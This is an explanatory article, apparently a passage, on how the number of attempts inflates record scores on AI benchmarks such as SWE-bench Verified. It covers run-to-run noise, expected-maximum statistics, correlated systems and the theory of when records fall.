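# Record scores and attempt counts in reading AI capability trends

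## What is a record score, and what counts as an attempt?

Researchers and companies track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking them, and it usually yields one number per system, the share of tasks the system gets right. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects such tests. The system reads the issue and writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

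A leaderboard is a public table that ranks results. Teams submit their own results to the SWE-bench leaderboard, as Martinez and Franch explain in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), and each entry has a name, a date, a score and a link. On 18 September 2025, Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries for SWE-bench Verified, from 59 distinct approaches. The best entry scored 76.8% and the median entry scored 46.6%.

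The record score is the highest score that anyone has reported on a benchmark up to a given date. Machine-learning papers call it the "state of the art", and *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) defines that phrase in the same way. The record score plotted against time gives the record curve, often called the frontier. The curve never falls, because a lower score doesn't replace the record. It shows only the entries that set records, not how many others were tried, so a climb from 60% to 77% looks the same whether it took ten attempts or ten thousand.

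*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) found that the SWE-bench Verified record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Its copy of the leaderboard from February 2026 has 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. The record also depends on whose results one counts. OpenAI put it at 80.9% that same month, up from 74.9% six months earlier. By June it had reached 95%, a score that Digital Applied (2026) took from Anthropic's own documentation for its model Claude Fable 5.

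OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Verified because of contamination: models have seen the tasks or their solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed. It is still useful for studying how records behave, because many of the attempts on it are public, down to the outcome of each task.

### Visible and hidden attempts

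An attempt is any scored try that could have become the reported result. The attempt count, N, is the number of attempts from which the reported best was chosen, including unpublished ones.

| Kind of attempt | What differs from one attempt to the next | What outsiders normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The trained system itself | Released models, seldom the internal candidates |
| Training seeds | The random numbers that start and steer otherwise identical training | Almost nothing |
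| Prompt variants | The wording of the instructions, and settings such as temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer) | The final choice, at best |
| Agent set-ups | The software around the model: its tools, its instructions, its rule for stopping | The set-up behind the published entry |
| Repeated runs | Chance alone | Often one score, with no count of runs |
| Submissions by many teams | Any of the above | Leaderboard entries |

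Even the last row is incomplete. Martinez and Franch note that articles about an entry sometimes report further results, such as those with other models, that never reach the leaderboard. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that papers often rely on a single run and too rarely state how many runs a score is based on. Developers' private versions are even harder to count, because a company can test many and release one.

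Repeated runs add only one to N when the published score is their average. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, each entry pairs a model with an agent tool, and its score is generally an average over several runs of the whole task set, as Epoch AI explains. Those runs count as one attempt because nobody picks the best of them. The 95% above is also one attempt, since it is an average of five trials. If Anthropic had published the best of the five, N would have been at least five.

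### The noise in a score

Any one attempt gives only an estimate of how good a system is:

$$\text{observed score} = \text{true score} + \text{noise}$$

The true score is the average that the system would get over endless fresh tasks and runs of the same kind. Noise is the gap between the observed score and the true score, and it comes from the particular tasks and runs, or from the particular votes on leaderboards where people vote for the better answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the *n* questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a system passes a share *p* of them, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the noise, is

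$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 79% on 500 tasks, roughly where the SWE-bench leaders stood in early 2026, has a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 75.4% to 82.6%. The standard error is smaller for scores near 0% or 100% (about 1.0 point at 95%), and halving it takes four times as many tasks.

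The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the shared passages. SWE-bench may have the same problem, since its tasks come from only 12 projects. The effect there seems small, because Xu and colleagues got almost the same estimate of the leaders' luck when they allowed results on tasks from the same project to be correlated.

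Miller also splits the noise into two sources. Let *x* be the chance that a system solves a given question, and let σ² be the randomness of its answer to that question. The variance of the score, which is the square of the standard error, is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

The term Var(*x*) reflects which questions were chosen for the benchmark, and the other term reflects randomness in the answers. Averaging over many runs reduces the variation from the answers but not from the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The simple standard error above suits accuracy on the wider set and is too large for accuracy on the fixed benchmark.

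When a developer makes ten attempts by running one system ten times on the same 500 tasks, the scores differ only because of randomness in the answers, since all ten runs share any luck in the choice of tasks. Scores from different systems can also differ because the tasks happen to suit one system better.

### How far one system's score moves between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the randomness of the answers. They paired three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two agent set-ups and tested the six combinations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at the model's usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within a set of ten runs with the same settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation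 from run to run ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. Qwen3-32B in the simpler set-up varied by 0.7 points at its usual temperature and by 1.2 points at 0. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to small differences introduced by rounding and request batching on the servers that run the models, and to the way each step of an agent's work builds on earlier ones. In one task from the Django web framework, two runs produced the same 93 tokens (word fragments) and then phrased the next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

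These figures also show how much of the total noise comes from reruns. Devstral-2 in the simpler set-up averaged 63.5% with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points, while the formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. Squaring both gives variances of about 1.2 and 4.8, so reruns account for about a quarter of the total variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. For DeepSWE-preview in the other set-up, reruns account for about half. These shares are rough because each standard deviation comes from only ten runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet model on 87 tasks, where close to a quarter of the variation in recorded scores depended on which run the benchmark had saved.

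Other tests from 2026 found a similar pattern. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, includes two configurations that use the same model and differ only in what happens after a failure, so their first-try results should be identical. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail. Most such flips cancel out in the total score. If each were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, 113 flips would typically shift the score by about 1.1 points.

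Noise of this size doesn't always change a ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on making software run faster. Eight agents ran every task three times, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The leader, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but the gaps at the top were wide enough that it came first in all three rounds and the same agent came second each time. The same agent also came last each time.

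Steps in a record are often much smaller. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point gap between two agents requires about nine runs of each, and a one-point gap requires 36. The median step in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025 was 0.8 points, which would require about 55 runs of each agent by the same formula.

### Three ways in which more attempts raise a record

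More attempts tend to raise a record score, by an amount that depends on what the attempts have in common and how the benchmark counts a success. In an invented example, a system faces 500 tasks. It always solves 300, solves another 100 half the time, and never solves the last 100. It solves 350 on average, so its average score is 70%. For simplicity, the example assumes that its true score is also 70%.

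The developer runs the system five times, gets 345, 352, 349, 358 and 346 tasks right, and publishes the 358 as 71.6%. A fresh retest, which scores the chosen winner again on new tasks, votes or runs that played no part in choosing it, would give 70% on average. The system has not improved, and the extra 1.6 points were luck. The best observed score tends to exceed the true score of the system that got it, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

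Suppose instead that the developer writes five different prompts, and that the resulting versions have true scores of 67%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 73%. These differences are the variant spread. Each version gets one run, and the strongest gets the highest score, solving 371 tasks, or 74.2%. On a retest it would score about 73%, so 1.2 points of the published score were luck. But its true score is 3 points above the average of the five, and anyone who uses this version gets that improvement. Trying several versions and keeping the best is ordinary engineering. A record that rises this way reflects a better system, though it also reflects the developer's budget for trying versions.

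Agent set-ups are probably the largest everyday source of variant spread. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the software around the model moved the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, far more than the standard error of about 2 points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, tested two models in three set-ups and found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. That effect is harder to tell from noise, because the test had only 50 tasks and a single score can have a standard error of 7 points. Epoch AI also varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of one unchanged set-up varied about as much, so those differences may not include any variant spread.

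In the last case, the developer goes back to the original system and gives it five tries at every task. A task counts as solved if any try succeeds. The 300 safe tasks stay solved. On each of the 100 uncertain ones, all five tries fail with probability 1/32, so the system solves about 97 of them. The score is now 79.4%, and a fresh retest under the same rule would give the same result. The system still solves only 70% of the tasks on the first try. The score now measures a different quantity, pass@5, where pass@N is the share of problems solved at least once in N tries.

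The gap can be much wider in practice. In the richer of the two set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks in one try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and only 15.5% in all five.

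## How much does the best score rise just because more attempts are made?

How much a developer gains from luck by publishing the best of several attempts depends on how many there are and how widely their scores scatter. To calculate it, let *F(x)* be the probability that a single attempt scores at most *x*. The best of *N* attempts stays at or below *x* only if all of them do. If the attempts are independent and share the same *F*, the probabilities multiply:

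$$P(\text{best} \le x) = F(x)^N$$

This formula is exact for any *N* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*). Suppose a system scores above 72% in one attempt out of ten, so that *F*(72%) is 0.9. With ten attempts, the chance that none scores above 72% is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 attempts, it is about 0.5%, so a published score above 72% is close to certain.

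Differentiating the formula gives the probability density of the best score, and averaging over that density gives the expected best of *N*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \int x \, N f(x)\, F(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

Here *f(x)* is the density of a single attempt's score. The factor *N* appears because any of the *N* attempts can have the highest score, and *F* is raised to a power because the other *N* − 1 scores must all be lower.

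A benchmark score averages hundreds of passes and failures, so its noise is usually close to a normal distribution, the bell curve. If the noise has standard deviation *s*, the integral reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \text{true score} + s \cdot e_N$$

where *e_N* is the expected best of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two attempts it is 1/√π, about 0.56. Larger values need numerical integration, and Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists them for every *N* up to 200. For the last three rows below, the values come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which sets *e_N* ≈ (0.2069 ln ln *N* + 0.942)⁴ and holds up to a hundred million attempts.

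| Attempts (*N*) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the true score | √(2 ln *N*) | Gain in points if *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 4.29 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 4.80 | 6.6 |

The last column uses the median run-to-run standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. We can also check the theory against their data. The bell curve is symmetric, so on average the worst of *N* attempts falls as far below the true score as the best rises above it, and the expected gap between them is 2*e_N* standard deviations. For ten attempts, Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, computes 3.078, twice the table's 1.54. Standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points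 should therefore produce gaps of about 2.2 to 5.5 points between the best and worst of ten runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points.

### Each further tenfold adds less

Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the expected best score by about one standard deviation (0.97). The next tenfold increase adds 0.73, and the two after that add about 0.6 and 0.5. A developer with 100 attempts would need about 2,600 in total to raise the expected best by one more standard deviation, and well over 150,000 to raise it by another. If a field makes ten times as many attempts every year, its record drifts upward even if the systems don't improve, but by less each year.

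Majumdar and colleagues take the typical maximum of *N* attempts to be the score that only one of them is expected to beat. The upper tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so this score solves *N* · e^(−x²/2) ≈ 1, which gives the usual approximation for large *N*, *x* ≈ √(2 ln *N*). Returns diminish so sharply because of the logarithm under the square root.

For small *N* the approximation is poor. It gives 2.15 for ten attempts, where the exact value is 1.54, and Gwern calls it "hopelessly inaccurate" in small samples. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper that needs the same quantity for a proof, includes the next term:

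$$e_N \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N} - \frac{\ln \ln N + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln N}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

The correction is 0.51 at ten attempts and 0.45 at a thousand, so √(2 ln *N*) − 0.5 is within about 0.1 of the right answer for any number of attempts from ten to 100,000.

Luck can plausibly explain only small gains in a best score. For a system with a true score of 60% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Chance alone could raise its best score by four or five points within tens of independent attempts, but raising it to 77% would take more than a hundred trillion.

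The best score also becomes more predictable as *N* grows. According to the formula in *Accurate approximation*, its standard deviation is 0.59 times that of a single attempt at *N* = 10, 0.43 times at 100 and 0.35 times at 1,000. Two laboratories that each make a thousand attempts with equally good systems will probably publish nearly the same inflated score. Their agreement is not evidence that either score is right, because both searches inflate the best score by about the same amount. Removing the inflation requires a fresh retest of the winner.

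### When the attempts are not equally good

So far every attempt has had the same true score. When true scores differ, luck matters less, because a weak system needs a lot of it to win. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options whose true values are evenly spaced, where the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The table below shows how far the winner's estimate exceeds its true value on average.

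| Spacing between true values | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that the winner is truly the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 0.85 in the first row is *e*₃, the expected best of three. Smith and Winkler issued the correction because a simulation error in their 2006 article made the overstatement shrink too quickly as the spacing between options grew. At a spacing of 1, the article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Even when the options differ by as much as the noise, the winner's estimate is inflated by almost two thirds as much as it would be if the options were equal.

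The formula with *e_N* also covers variant spread. If the true scores of a developer's versions follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the best of *N* versions is on average *s* · *e_N* better than the typical one. This gain also grows more slowly as *N* increases.

### Three families of limits

Neither noise nor variant spread has to follow a bell curve. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem covers the general case, and does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. It describes the highest of *N* independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled as *N* grows. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a fixed shape, that shape belongs to one of three families. The upper tail of the original distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare, determines which one.

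| Family | Upper tail of a single attempt | Typical best of *N* | Effect of ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (Weibull) | Ends at a ceiling, near which the density follows a power β − 1 of the remaining distance | Approaches the ceiling | Divides the remaining gap by 10^(1/β) |
| Light-tailed (Gumbel) | Has no ceiling, but falls faster than any power of *x* | About √(2 ln *N*) for the normal, ln *N* for the exponential | Adds a shrinking amount for the normal, the same 2.3 each time for the exponential |
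| Heavy-tailed (Fréchet) | Falls like a power, *x*^−(1+α) | Grows like *N*^(1/α) | Multiplies the best by 10^(1/α) |

If true scores have a ceiling, extra attempts soon add little to the best one. Suppose agent set-ups have true scores spread uniformly between 67% and 73%. The best of ten has an expected true score of 72.5%, and the best of a hundred 72.9%, so the last 90 set-ups add less than half a point.

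When scores have a heavy tail, the best score can keep rising substantially with more attempts. If α is 2, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the best result by about 3.2, and the thousandth attempt may beat all earlier ones by a wide margin. Someone who stopped after ten attempts would badly underestimate what the method can reach.

A percentage score cannot have a heavy tail, because nothing scores above 100%. For a system with a true score of 79% on 500 tasks, that ceiling is more than 11 standard errors away, and no realistic number of attempts comes near it. Over the range that attempts do reach, the noise behaves like the light-tailed normal distribution. The ceiling starts to matter for systems scoring in the high nineties. Quantities with no upper limit, such as how many times faster a program runs after an agent has worked on it, can have heavy tails, and for those the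 table of *e_N* may understate how much the best result improves with more attempts.

The theorem is less useful at everyday values of *N*. Majumdar and colleagues warn that maxima approach their limiting shapes so slowly that simulations and experiments rarely show them clearly. With tens or thousands of attempts, it is safer to work from *F(x)^N* directly and use the three families only to judge whether further attempts will keep raising the best score.

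### A thousand equally good classifiers

Møllersen and Holsbø apply *F(x)^N* to machine-learning contests, where many teams submit classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) and the organisers score them on one test set. The 2026 revision of their paper, *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, uses "state of the art" only for the best classifier's true performance, not for the highest observed score.

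Their opening example is a contest to predict coin flips, where every classifier's true accuracy is 50%. The organisers test each entry on 20 flips, and someone announces a breakthrough if an entry gets at least 18 right, or 90%. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of hits and misses, 211 contain 18 or more hits, so one entry succeeds with probability of about 0.0002. With 1,000 independent entries, the chance of at least one false breakthrough is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000, or about 18%, even though nobody has cheated or tuned an entry to the test.

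For a realistic test set they count correct answers exactly instead of assuming a bell curve. If *X* is the number of correct answers by one classifier and *m* is the number of classifiers, then

$$F(x) = P(X \le x)^m = \left( \sum_{l=0}^{x} P(X = l) \right)^m$$

is the probability that no classifier gets more than *x* answers right. They use it to work out what a contest would report if every entry had exactly the same true accuracy:

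| Classifiers | Test items | True accuracy of every classifier | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 90% | 91.35% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 90% | 91.73% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 90% | 91.96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 92.94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 90.96% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 85% | 87.07% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% | 96.24% |

Increasing the number of entries from 100 to 5,000 adds only 0.6 points to the best score. The size of the test set matters more. With 1,000 entries, the best score rises by 2.9 points on a 1,000-item test and by less than one point on a 10,000-item test. The normal approximation is close to these exact values. For 1,000 entries at 90% accuracy on 3,000 items, it gives a gain of 1.78 points (3.24 times the standard error of 0.55), compared with an exact gain of 1.73. It is slightly too high because scores near 100% have a thinner upper tail than the normal distribution.

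The same inflation puts new classifiers at a disadvantage. Møllersen and Holsbø add one more classifier to the thousand, with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, more than a point higher than that of any existing entry. This is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around 90% for a single classifier, so a score that high would ordinarily count as significantly better. But the new classifier has to beat the highest of a thousand scores, which averages 91.73%, and it does so only 10% of the time. A record built from many attempts therefore hides some real progress as well as overstating some systems, and a field that accepts only new records will discard most improvements of this size.

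### Systems that fail on the same tasks

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, but AI systems tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. If a test set happens to contain many easy tasks, every system's score goes up. Picking the best score adds to this rise only through luck that differs between systems.

Suppose that the scores of any two systems have correlation ρ, and that all systems have the same true score and the same standard error *s*. Each score is then the true score plus a shared part and a private part:

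$$\text{score}_i = \text{true score} + s\sqrt{\rho}\, Z_0 + s\sqrt{1-\rho}\, Z_i$$

The *Z*s are independent draws from the standard normal. *Z*₀ is the same for everyone and averages zero, so only the private part contributes to the expected best:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \text{true score} + s \cdot e_N \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Suppose 100 systems each have a true score of 70% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, where the standard error is 2.05 points. If their results are independent, any two systems agree (both pass or both fail) on 58% of the tasks, and the expected best score is 70 + 2.51 × 2.05, or 75.1%. If the results of any two systems have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 79% of the tasks, and the expected best score falls to 73.6%. At a correlation of 0.8, they agree on about 92% of the tasks, and the expected best score is 72.3%, about the same as for five independent systems.

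The best score rises less with repeated runs of one system than with independent systems, because all the reruns share the same choice of tasks. For Devstral-2 in the simpler of Bjarnason and colleagues' two set-ups, that choice accounts for about three quarters of the total variance. The correlation between reruns is therefore about 0.75, which multiplies the expected gain by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The best of ten reruns gains about 1.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the best of ten independent systems with the same standard error.

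The formula with a single ρ is a simplification, since some pairs of systems resemble each other more than others. The direction of the effect holds more generally for normal noise. By Slepian's lemma, as stated in *On the cover time of the emerging giant*, if the scores in one group differ from each other by less, pair by pair, than those in another, the first group's expected best is no higher. Whatever the pattern of correlations, the gain never exceeds *s*√(2 ln *N*), which independent systems approach as *N* grows. For real leaderboards, Xu and colleagues let the correlation vary from pair to pair and estimate the gain from the task-by-task results.

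Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 items. A pairwise correlation of 0.36 lowered the expected best score from 91.73% to 91.40%. The simple formula gives a rise of √(1 − 0.36) × 1.73 = 1.38 points above the true accuracy, close to the simulated 1.40. The correlation also doubled the standard deviation of the best score, from 0.18 to 0.35 points, because shared luck moves all the scores together. When the classifiers were independent but their true accuracies were spread evenly between 87.5% and 90%, the expected best was 91.29%. Combining this spread with the correlation lowered it to 91.01%.

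The correlation of 0.36 is probably too low. The paper bases it on top models for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, which had an average accuracy of 75.6% and gave matching outcomes 85% of the time. Putting those two figures into the paper's own formula gives a correlation of about 0.59, which would make the gain about 1.1 points instead of 1.4. The paper suggests that correlation between models explains a common pattern in which teams in a young field try very different models and report over-optimistic results, then report more realistic ones as they converge on variants of the same model. Its simulations are consistent with that account but don't test it.

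### Three contests

Møllersen and Holsbø also try to estimate the true performance of a contest's best entry from the published scores. They use shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls every score towards a common value. They choose that value so that a simulated contest among the shrunken entries produces, on average, the real contest's winning score. In their own simulations, where the best entry's true performance is 90%, this removes between about a quarter and half of the inflation, so the estimate is still too high.

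In a machine-learning contest on Kaggle, 3,558 teams competed to predict obesity risk on 13,840 test items. The winner scored 91.16%, and the method estimates the best entry's true performance at 90.50%. The difference is only 0.66 points, but about a quarter of the teams scored above 90.50%.

In a contest to recognise diseases in photographs of cassava leaves, 3,752 teams competed on about 15,000 test images. The winner scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%. Luck is unlikely to explain the winning score. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated the contest, treating each observed score as the true one, an assumption that favours the luck explanation. The expected best score was still lower than the winner's.

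The largest correction is for a contest to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. The organisers ranked entries by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen melanoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Fewer than 2% of the images showed melanomas, so the ranking depended on few cases and the noise was large. The method lowers the winning AUC from 0.949 to 0.899.

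The estimate that no entry had a true AUC above 0.899 is hard to accept as it stands, because 2,013 teams, almost two thirds of the field, scored higher. Even if every team's true AUC were exactly 0.899, independent noise would be expected to put only about half of them above it. Either the estimate is too low, or the test images happened to suit most entries at once. Møllersen and Holsbø say that assuming independence overstates the bias, and that the contest had several likely sources of correlation, including a common training set and similar pretrained models.

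## How often would records fall if attempts multiplied but ability stood still?

New attempts keep setting records even when nobody's systems improve, and the theory of records gives the odds. Suppose that every attempt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution and that no two scores are exactly equal. After *n* attempts, each of the *n* is equally likely to have the highest score, so the latest one has it with probability 1/*n*. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, adds up these probabilities, counting the first attempt as a record, to get the expected number of records:

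$$\mathbb{E}[\text{records}] = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

With ability fixed, the expected number of records is about 5.2 after 100 attempts, 7.5 after 1,000 and 9.8 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 records. The shape of the score distribution makes no difference, because a record depends only on the order of the scores. Actual counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 records after 1,000 attempts.

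The same reasoning shows how long a record is likely to last. The record after *n* attempts still stands after *m* attempts if the highest of all *m* scores was among the first *n*, which has probability *n*/*m*. So a record has an even chance of lasting until the total number of attempts doubles, and a one-in-ten chance of lasting through a tenfold increase. Very long waits are common enough that the average wait is infinite. Long plateaus with occasional jumps are therefore normal when ability stays constant.

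Benchmark scores can tie because a test with 500 tasks, for example, has only 501 possible scores. A tie doesn't set a new record, so records are a little rarer than the formula predicts. Wergen (2012) reports in *Records in stochastic processes* that such rounding matters most for scores with a ceiling and hardly at all for heavy-tailed ones.

### Attempts that grow every year

Records become rarer with each attempt, but they need not become rarer with each year. In 1975 Yang proposed a model to explain why Olympic records fell so often. In each period *t*, a batch of *N_t* new attempts arrives, all drawn from the same fixed distribution. Every attempt so far is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that period *t* brings a record is its share of all attempts to date:

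$$P_t = \frac{N_t}{N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_t}$$

If ability stays constant and attempts grow by a factor *a* each period, the chance that a period sets a new record approaches 1 − 1/*a*. For example, if there are 2 attempts in the first period, then 4, 8 and 16, the second period has 4 of the 6 attempts so far, so its chance of a record is 67%. The chance falls to 57% in the third period and 53% in the fourth, and approaches 50% if attempts keep doubling. Records would then keep falling in about half of all periods without any improvement in ability.

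| Growth in attempts per period (*a*) | Chance of a record in a period | Average wait, in periods | Average number of records per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 7% | 13.5 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The last column also counts records beaten later in the same period. It equals ln *a* because the expected number of records grows with the logarithm of total attempts, which grow by a factor of *a* each period.

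Yang put population growth at a factor of about 1.08 over the four years between Olympic Games. At that rate, a given event would see a new record about once in 13.5 Games, or every 54 years. Records fell far more often, and Yang concluded that population growth could not be the main reason. Yang used population as a stand-in for attempts, and the number of people who train seriously for an event can grow faster than the population. But for a record to fall at every second Games on average, attempts would have to double every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year.

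The SWE-bench Verified record rose 13 times in 2025. As a rough guide, by the same arithmetic, total attempts would have to grow about 440,000-fold within the year for equally good systems to set that many records on average.

### How high the record climbs

Increasing the number of attempts also raises the record. Suppose the total number of attempts grows tenfold every year and ability stays fixed. The table shows the expected record, in standard deviations above the average score, for three distributions.

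| Year | Attempts so far | Exponential scores | Normal scores | Scores spread evenly up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.93 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 100 | 4.19 | 2.51 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6.49 | 3.24 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.79 | 3.85 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 11.09 | 4.38 | 1.73 |

With an exponential tail, the record rises linearly, by about 2.3 standard deviations a year. Wergen's review explains that this happens because the exponential distribution is memoryless, so if a score exceeds some level, the average excess is the same however high that level is. Each new record therefore beats the old one by the same average margin, and when attempts grow exponentially, records arrive at a constant rate.

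If scores are normally distributed, the record rises ever more slowly, roughly with the square root of time. If scores have a ceiling, the record almost stops rising after the second year. Running speed may have such a ceiling. *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008) uses race results to estimate maximum speeds for greyhounds, thoroughbreds and elite human runners, and finds current records close to them.

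If scores have a heavy-tailed distribution and attempts grow tenfold every year, the record grows by the same factor each year, and that factor is larger when the tail exponent α is smaller. This looks like exponential technological progress, even though the distribution never changes.

A straight record curve is therefore not proof of improvement by itself. However, noise in a benchmark score is close to normal, so it is a poor explanation for a long straight climb. Attempts would have to grow faster and faster to keep the line straight. After the first 100 attempts, the growth factor needed for each further standard deviation rises from 26 to about 60. The true scores of the versions that developers try could have a longer tail, but a straight climb from that source would reflect better versions, so the gains would survive a fresh retest.

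### Steady improvement can look exactly the same

Yang's result led Ballerini and Resnick to model improvement directly. In their model there is one attempt per period, and its score is a draw from a fixed distribution plus a steady drift:

$$X_t = Y_t + ct$$

Here *Y_t* is the random part and *c* is the improvement per period. If the random part has a finite average, the chance of a record again settles at a constant above zero. Krug gives a formula for the Gumbel distribution, F(*x*) = exp(−e^(−*x*/*b*)), where F(*x*) is the chance that a draw is at most *x* and *b* measures the spread. The long-run chance of a record is 1 − e^(−*c*/*b*).

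This has the same form as Yang's 1 − 1/*a*, with *a* = e^(*c*/*b*), and the match goes deeper than the formula. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, use a special property of the Gumbel distribution. With *b* = 1, shifting the distribution is equivalent to raising it to a power:

$$F(x - ct) = F(x)^{e^{ct}}$$

The left side is the chance that one attempt, improved by *ct*, scores at most *x*, and the right side is the chance that the best of e^(*ct*) unimproved attempts does. The two scores therefore have exactly the same distribution.

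Two hypothetical fields both have Gumbel scores. In one, ability rises by 0.69 each period while the number of attempts stays the same, and in the other, ability is fixed while attempts double each period. The best score of each period follows the same distribution in both fields, so their records have the same typical heights and spacing. No analysis of the record curve can tell the fields apart without a count of the attempts or a fresh retest of old and new systems.

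The equivalence is exact only for Gumbel scores, but it is somewhat relevant in practice because the best of many light-tailed scores approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. With normal scores, the record curve bends if attempts grow and stays straight if ability improves steadily, though the difference can be too small to see over a few years.

Records are easier to interpret when the number of attempts is known, as it is for temperatures. A weather station records one maximum for each calendar day each year, so in a stable climate the chance that year *n* sets a heat record for a given day is 1/*n*. Any excess must come from a change in temperatures. Wergen reports that 202 European stations had about 40% more heat records between 1975 and 2005 than a stable climate would produce, although daily maximums were rising by only about 0.015 standard deviations a year.

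### What the gaps between records can show

If nobody has counted the attempts, the spacing of the records might still help show whether ability improved. In Yang's model, a record in one period does not affect the chance of a record in the next. Steady improvement in ability usually breaks this independence.

Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) suggest a test on this basis in *On the Records*, which they wrote in 72 hours as postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute. They expect records to cluster under steady improvement. When the spread of scores widens over time, they expect one record to make another less likely, and they treat a growing population as a special case of this.

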